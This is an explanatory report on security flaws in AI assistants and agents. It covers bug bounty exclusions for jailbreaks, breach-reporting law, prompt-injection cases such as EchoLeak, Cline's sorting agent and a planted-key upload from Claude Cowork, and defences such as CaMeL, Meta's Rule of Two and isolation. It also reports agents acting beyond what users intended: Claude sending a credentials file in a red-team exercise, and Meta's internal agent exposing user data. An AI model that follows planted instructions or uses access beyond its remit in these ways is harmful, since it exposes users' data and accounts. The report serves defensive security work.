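Companies have practical reasons to exclude most jailbreaks. A user who gets a chatbot to write an insult has not gained access to anyone's data. A jailbreak can also have almost endless variations, and a developer can rarely fix the cause with one change. Paying for each one would be expensive and could delay work on flaws that expose customers. Digital Applied, a company that compared OpenAI's two programmes, writes that even the safety programme excludes jailbreaks.

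OWASP includes system prompt leakage in its list of security risks but warns developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

There are good objections, however. Microsoft's test is whether other users are harmed, but a jailbreak can hurt people who don't use the product, such as when a model helps someone attack a hospital's network. A prompt that looks harmless may also contain the names of tools an attacker wants to reach. A researcher who gets neither payment nor an answer has less reason to keep a finding private.

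An exclusion can also hide the start of a longer attack. In Cline's case, text planted in the title of a bug report might have looked harmless to someone who tested only the model's reply. But the agent could also run commands and reach a cache that another job used to publish software. Whether an injection affects other people depends on what the model is connected to, which an outside researcher may not know when reporting it.

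Companies can reasonably refuse to pay for every jailbreak, but they need another way to receive reports of the serious ones. Separate safety programmes give researchers a place to send these reports. They help customers less, because safety reports don't normally lead to a CVE or another public record.

### Legal duties to report

Breach notification laws deal mainly with what data was exposed rather than how the attack worked. Meta's entry with the Maine Attorney General describes the breach as "Other", although the state's form has a category for external hacking. The entry doesn't mention a language model, so someone searching official records for AI incidents could find it only through the name of the attached notice, which includes the words "AI Support Tool".

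Meta gave affected users a similarly general explanation. Its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated June 12, attributes the incident to "a bug in our account recovery system" and states that Meta had fixed it. A week earlier, Meta's letter to Nebraska had still listed the repair as a future task. The notice is consistent with Meta's account of the flaw, but users could not tell from it whether the assistant had made a mistake.

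The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies regardless of the technique. At the time Meta discovered the takeovers, the law required a company to notify the responsible authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk was high, the company also had to tell the people affected. For a discovery on May 31, the deadline for notifying the authority would have been June 3. It is not publicly known how many of the stolen accounts belonged to people in the EU.

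Other EU rules depend on the type of product or service:

- NIS2, a directive on network security, covers social networks among other services. It requires a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, although each country has to put the directive into its own law.
- The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. A demonstration by researchers does not trigger this duty.
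- The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, and with general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. An assistant that resets passwords for a social network would not normally be a high-risk system, and Meta denies that the AI caused the takeovers.

EU rules could therefore require a company to report the Instagram takeovers quickly, mainly because of the data and the service involved rather than the use of AI.

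Public AI incident databases fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects reports of harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers similar events from the news. Both can include events before their cause is confirmed, so they are useful for finding cases but a poor basis for deciding whether an attacker manipulated a model or a check was missing. They also depend heavily on publicity, so a theft of famous accounts is much more likely to appear than an unpublicised failure inside a company.

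### Meta's internal agent in March 2026

An incident without an attacker shows how much these systems differ. In March 2026, an AI agent that Meta used internally caused a critical security incident, exposing sensitive user data to people not allowed to see it. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes this briefly, citing The Information. Its account of the incident mentions no hacker, planted text or jailbreak.

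Such an incident would be unlikely to receive a CVE identifier, because the CVE rules advise against assigning them to products that were never publicly available. CVSS scores are based on someone exploiting a flaw, so scoring the incident would require a hypothetical attacker. There would be no hostile technique to record in ATLAS. A bug bounty would not help much either, since outside researchers could not normally test the agent.

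The other classification systems can cover this case. If the agent had permissions it did not need, OWASP would call this excessive agency. If the software failed to limit who could see the data, CWE-862 or CWE-863 might apply. The classification depends on what the agent did. An agent that changes access settings itself needs different limits from one that gives an employee bad advice.

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure to people without authorisation, so exposing EU users' data to the wrong employees could count even without an attacker. Many US state laws exempt good-faith access by employees, which could exclude the same event. An AI incident database could include it whether or not the law treats it as a breach.

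The "critical" rating also describes the incident's consequences. Meta could justify it by the sensitivity of the data, even if nobody misused it. A security programme that looks only for attackers would miss the incident, although affected users' data would be just as exposed as in an attack.

### Labels for the cases

The table gives the closest label that the published facts support. The types of flaw are interpretations, not official assignments.

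| Case | Closest type of flaw | Prompt injection? | Public record or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | Weak password recovery (CWE-640) | No, if Meta's account is right | State breach notices; no known CVE |
| ServiceNow's BodySnatcher | Weak authentication (CWE-1390) | No | CVE-2025-12420 |
| Other users' prompts in the Meta AI chatbot | Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | No | $10,000 bounty |
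| Muse's exported files | Disputed; exposed credentials if the keys work elsewhere | No | Bug bounty report |
| Muse's shared chats | Secret placed in a hostname | No | Researchers' disclosure |
| Seller's address given out by Muse | Excessive agency, if the seller had not approved it | No | News reports |
| Signal messages read by Muse | Disputed consent | No | News reports |
| Bank balances in a Muse chat | Misinformation if invented; data disclosure if real | No sign of it | Employees' posts |
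| Muse's virtual machine escapes | Flaws in virtualisation software | No | One probably related to CVE-2026-53359 |
| Muse's Mac app | Unprotected setting that exposed a login token | No | Public zero-day, since fixed |
| Muse flaw reported in September | Unknown | Unknown | SEV-2 at first |
| NebuSec's attack on Muse | Browser flaw, incorrect authorisation (CWE-863) and kernel flaw | Not needed | Researchers' reports |
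| EchoLeak in Copilot | Prompt injection (CWE-1427), faulty filter and open relay | Yes | CVE-2025-32711; 9.3 or 7.5 |
| SearchLeak in Copilot | Text in a link treated as the user's request, late filter and open relay | Yes, through a link | CVE-2026-42824; 6.5 or 7.5 |
| CoSnitch in Copilot | Malicious links and planted memories | Yes | Researchers' disclosure |
| ReLeak in Copilot | Prompt injection with three ways to send data out | Yes | 8.6 for the code-running flaw |
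| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT | Prompt injection | Yes | Researchers' disclosure |
| Cline's sorting agent | Prompt injection, excessive agency and shared cache | Yes | Khan's disclosure |
| Cline's tampered release | Malicious code published with a stolen credential | Very probably the first step | Advisory with low severity; MAL-2026-1380 |
| Meta's internal agent | Excessive agency or faulty authorisation | No sign of it | Reported as critical; no known CVE |

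## How such flaws are fixed

A developer can fix a flaw in an AI assistant by removing a capability or a code path, enforcing a check in ordinary software outside the model, filtering what the model reads and writes, or training the model to resist attacks. Removing a capability or enforcing a check can fix a flaw completely. Filtering and training only make an attack less likely to succeed.

### What each repair can guarantee

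| Repair | Example | What it can guarantee | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a power or code path | Cline removes the agent that read bug reports | Nobody can misuse the power by this route | They lose the function |
| Enforcing a check outside the model | A server refuses to send a reset link to an unregistered address | Every request that passes through the check obeys the rule | The rule also blocks some legitimate requests |
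| Filtering inputs and outputs | A classifier scans emails for planted instructions | Fewer attacks get through | The filter also removes harmless text |
| Training the model | A developer rewards the model for ignoring planted instructions | Attacks succeed less often | The model may ignore or refuse reasonable requests |

A check in ordinary software applies the same rule to every request, however it is worded, and programmers can search the code for paths that bypass it. A classifier or a trained model learns from examples and may fail on an attack unlike those examples. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that get through.

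Some output filters are really checks. An app that never loads images from outside doesn't have to recognise a malicious one.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against planted instructions. Its attacking program rewrote the planted text over six rounds, using only the success or failure of each version as feedback. A classifier called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. With PIGuard or a similar filter, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed text the agents needed.

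PIGuard did worst when the user let outside content determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. Attacks succeeded in 54% of these cases, compared with 17% when the request specified everything. An attacker's text can look like one more item on the list, so a filter that searches for instructions has difficulty distinguishing it from the real items.

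Training also leaves a gap when the harmful instruction comes from the rightful user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have prevented this.

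Checks can also fail, because they stop only what their rules cover. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. A planted file contained an attacker's access key for that service and instructions to use it to upload the user's other files. The address was approved, so the upload was allowed, and the files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic now also requires each request to include the session's own token.

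A correct check can also come too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, but it used to read the folder's settings first, and those settings could start commands. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask before it reads the settings.

### A password reset that the model cannot misdirect

The following pseudocode shows how a company could let an assistant start password resets without trusting the assistant's judgement. It is not Meta's code.

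```
# The only reset tool the model can call
function request_reset(username):
    account = find_account(username)
    if account exists and has had few recent resets:
        send_reset_link(account.registered_email)
    return "If the account exists, we have sent a link
            to its registered address."
```

# The only way to register a new address
function add_email(session, new_address):
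    if session has no valid login: refuse
    if session has no recent second proof: refuse
    send a code to new_address
    if the user enters the correct code:
        register new_address
```

The model supplies only a username. A thief may convince it that he owns the account, but the tool has no field for an email address, so the reset link goes to the owner. The reply is the same whether or not the account exists, so strangers can't use the tool to find out which usernames are taken. The limit on recent resets keeps anyone from flooding the owner with emails.

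The second function is necessary because the attackers on Instagram asked the assistant to link a new address. Sending links only to registered addresses does not protect an account if a stranger can register an address first.

A company could instead let the model pass on an address and have the server compare it with the one on file. This works as long as every code path makes the comparison, and Meta says one of its paths did not. Removing the address field avoids that risk.

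David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, a principle that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant talking to an unidentified visitor could then do only what the visitor could do on the login page.

### Owners who have lost their address

The pseudocode does not help an owner who has lost access to the registered email address. Any solution has to accept other evidence of ownership, and each kind fails for some people. Backup codes, for example, are easy to check, but many owners will not have kept them.

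The company can also ask for a selfie or an identity document. Ordinary software can enforce the result, but the check itself is still probabilistic. In an invented example, 9,900 owners and 100 thieves apply. A check that rejects 3% of owners and accepts 5% of thieves locks out 297 owners and lets in five thieves. A stricter setting that rejects 10% of owners and accepts 1% of thieves locks out 990 owners and lets in one thief. Any company that uses such a check has to choose between locking out more owners and letting in more thieves.

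A waiting period gives the real owner time to object. The company notifies every address and device on file and changes nothing for, say, a week. If a thief already controls the account, however, they can keep using it during that week. Freezing the account would prevent this, but then anyone could lock a stranger out just by filing a claim.

An assistant can still explain the options, collect the evidence and open a case, as long as it cannot approve the case. Human reviewers can decide difficult cases, though they are expensive and attackers can deceive them too.

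### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers also need a way to spot dangerous combinations of powers before an attack. The lethal trifecta, which Willison blamed for leaks like EchoLeak, combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent without private data has nothing to leak, and an attacker has no way to instruct an agent that reads only trusted text.

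*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists such flaws in more than a dozen products. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This leaves the underlying weakness in place, as it did in Copilot. Users can also create the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from different companies, and no single vendor can prevent that.

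Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection* that the trifecta covers only data theft. The Instagram attackers did not need the assistant to send them private data, because a password reset was enough.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, covers harmful actions as well. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

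- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide "another reliable means of validation". In Meta's example, an email agent receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real data, or have a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient.

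Willison considered this the best practical advice available but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could not change anything important. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

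Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but developers still have to recognise which systems are sensitive. They can easily overlook one, as Cline's shared cache shows.

Meta's Instagram assistant had all three properties. Requiring approval from the person in the chat would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker would have given it. Comparing email addresses would have counted as validation, but Meta says this step failed. The assistant may therefore have complied with the rule on paper. Even when the rule shows that a check is necessary, someone still has to test that the check works.

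### Planning without reading untrusted text

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, takes the separation further. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads outside content, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that, in Willison's design, planted text could still make the quarantined model return false information, such as the wrong email address.

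CaMeL addresses this by tracking where each piece of information came from. Suppose a user asks it to find Ana's address in the latest email and send her the time of a meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
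3. The quarantined model finds an address in the email. The address inherits the untrusted label.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule about recipients. If the address is not one the user already trusts, it asks the user or refuses.

Planted text in the email can change the address, but it cannot add a step that forwards the whole inbox. The labels also record who may read each piece of information, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). The interpreter can therefore stop a private document from going to an outsider even if the recipient's address is genuine.

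CaMeL was the most effective defence that Ma and colleagues tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 40.4% with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an earlier completion rate of 67%, so the reduction depends heavily on the model and the setup.

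Some of the drawbacks come from planning in advance. If the next step depends on what an email says, the privileged model has to plan for every possibility without reading the email. Strict rules also block legitimate actions that use untrusted information, such as paying the amount on a genuine invoice. The operator or user has to write and maintain these rules.

Some designs reduce task completion less, but the size of the reduction also varies. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls, lowered completion by at most seven percentage points in the main test by Ma and colleagues. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, it reduced completion with GPT-4o mini from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, kept completion at 43.3% on those tasks, and 2.9% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

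CaMeL cannot stop every attack, even when it works as designed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses a task in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. If an attacker wrote the file, the agent must follow the attacker's instructions to do what the user asked. CaMeL's designers do not try to prevent this kind of attack.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and found another limit. The agent's plan contained branches for different situations, such as closing a cookie notice if one appeared. A malicious advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could make the agent take that branch and click on the advertisement. An attacker could therefore influence which of the planned steps the agent carried out without adding any new ones.

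### Isolation and hidden credentials

Isolation limits the damage from an attack that gets past the other defences. Developers can run the agent in a virtual machine, give it only the files it needs, and restrict where it can send data. They can also keep passwords where the agent cannot read them, as Meta does with Muse.

NebuSec's attack on Muse showed that passwords should not be kept in the agent's own virtual machine. Anthropic keeps Cowork's stored credentials outside the virtual machine, so an attacker who took over that machine would find only a temporary token with limited powers, which Anthropic can cancel separately.

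Hiding a password does not prevent misuse of the access it gives. If the agent is allowed to send email, an attacker who controls it can send email without learning the password. Isolation also blocks an employer's security software. Anthropic's business customers complained that they could not monitor what happened inside Cowork's machine, and the company now lets them export logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

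### Human approval and its limits

Asking the user before each risky action works as a safeguard only if the user pays attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate does not prove carelessness, but the declining attention supports Meta executives' worry about users approving requests by reflex. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such prompts can create an "illusion of oversight".

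Asking users for permission less often can help. Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a restricted area of the computer, which reduced permission requests by 84%. It also introduced an automatic mode in which a classifier decides whether to allow many actions. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore treats it as a supplement to isolation.

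Tallam and Miller suggest requiring stronger checks for riskier actions. An agent could read a calendar after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file, and require stronger proof before transferring money. This is reasonable if the confirmation shows the user enough to judge the action, but few office workers can judge a complicated computer command.

### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection completely

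David C compares the present situation with the early years of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had spread without adequate protection, and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave with language models, but without a complete fix. He advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

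OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do. OpenAI is optimistic that fast repairs can keep reducing the risk. Such repairs can limit how long each attack works, but the first victims may still be harmed before the company notices.

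*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt one type of defence, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Suppose the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and small changes to a prompt cause only small changes in the wrapper's output. A prompt exactly on the border of what is unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper changes none of these, so by continuity it cannot change the border prompt either. The paper also proves that, under further conditions, some prompts beyond the border remain unsafe after rewriting.

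The proof does not cover fixed blocklists, filters on the model's output, human review, or a server that refuses to send a reset link to a stranger.

Other researchers are more hopeful. Foerster and colleagues kept up to 57% of the performance of leading computer-use agents while preventing planted text from adding actions to the plan. They conclude that "rigorous security and utility can coexist". *The LLMbda Calculus* reports almost perfect security for its own system, with no loss in completed tasks. But even CaMeL's designers said in their paper that prompt injection was not yet solved.

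The two sides are partly discussing different things. David C doubts that a model can reliably separate instructions from data, whereas Foerster and colleagues assume that an attacker can fool the model, and they limit what happens next. Their approach works best when the user can specify the steps and recipients in advance. Nobody has shown how to make an agent safe if its job is to follow whatever instructions are in the latest email.

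Official and industry advice mostly reflects this view. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief recommends limits outside the model, with classifiers as an additional layer. It suggests granting permissions for one task and withdrawing them afterwards, although this is inconvenient for recurring tasks. David C adds that operators should log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. Anthropic points to guidance on adopting AI agents, issued by six government agencies led by Australia's cyber security centre. It also points to a NIST project on how agents should prove their identity and receive authorisation.

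*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and recommends that only trusted staff use AI for sensitive operations until tested checks exist outside the model. A company that followed this advice could not let a public chatbot reset passwords until it had tested those checks.

### Disclosing and verifying a repair

Customers usually cannot inspect a repair to a hosted assistant, and if the company does not announce it, they may never learn that their data was at risk. A useful disclosure would cover when the flaw existed, what an attacker could access, how the company searched for victims and what it changed.

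Researchers normally report a flaw privately so the company can fix it before criminals learn of it. This works only if the company responds, as Cline's case showed. Publishing the exact text of an attack carries an unusual risk, because AI agents may read the report. When Anthropic's staff shared the prompt from the credential exercise in an internal chat, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

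To verify a repair, testers should repeat the original attack, then vary the wording, the file format and the route by which data leaves. Microsoft had already fixed one leak through Bing when Cato's researchers found another. If the repair is an ordinary check in code, testers can try every code path that leads to the protected action. They should repeat the tests after each change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

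Testing filters and training also requires many attempts. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So even after 300 failed attacks, the success rate could be 1%, and a new kind of attack may succeed more often.

If credentials may have leaked, the company has to replace them and then confirm that the old ones no longer work. Cline skipped the confirmation. The company also has to look for changes an intruder left behind, such as new email addresses, extra administrators or altered memories.

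Companies should tell affected users early enough for them to act. Leaks can be difficult to investigate because, as Anthropic notes, a leak by an agent may appear in the logs only as a successful, authorised request. While it investigates, a company can still warn users about what might have happened.

The table compares the repairs in the main cases.

| Case | Time to fix | What changed | Remaining risk |
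|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | Tool off on the day of discovery, at least 44 days after the misuse began | Meta disabled the tool and cancelled reset links; the email check needed a separate repair | Owners without their old address; similar flaws in other recovery routes |
| ServiceNow's BodySnatcher | One week after the report | ServiceNow repaired the identity check and removed an example agent | Customers' own weak connections and unused agents |
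| Muse's exported files | Not closed | Meta made exporting easier | Unclear whether the SSH keys open other systems |
| Muse's shared chats | Not public | Meta suspended sharing | Chat titles in outside databases |
| Muse's virtual machine escapes | Several weeks from August 27, 2026 | Meta fixed flaws and restricted software and network access | Undiscovered escapes |
| Muse's Mac app | Within a day of disclosure | Meta removed a setting | Other malicious programs on the user's Mac |
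| Muse flaw reported in September | Not public | Meta added a clearer warning; other changes not public | Unknown, like the cause |
| NebuSec's attack on Muse | Before publication, according to NebuSec | Meta fixed the three flaws | New browser or kernel flaws |
| Claude Cowork's file uploads | Not public | Anthropic required the session's own token | Misuse of other approved addresses |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | About four months | Microsoft fixed flaws in the surrounding web software | Other planted instructions and ways out |
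| ReLeak in Copilot | At most 50 days for one flaw, about 12 to 16 weeks for two | Microsoft repaired the three reported flaws | Other planted instructions and ways out |
| Cline's sorting agent | 39 days after the first report, 30 minutes after publication | Cline removed the agent | A stolen credential that still worked |
| Cline's tampered release | Eight hours | Cline published a clean version and later disabled the old publishing method | OpenClaw on computers until users remove it |
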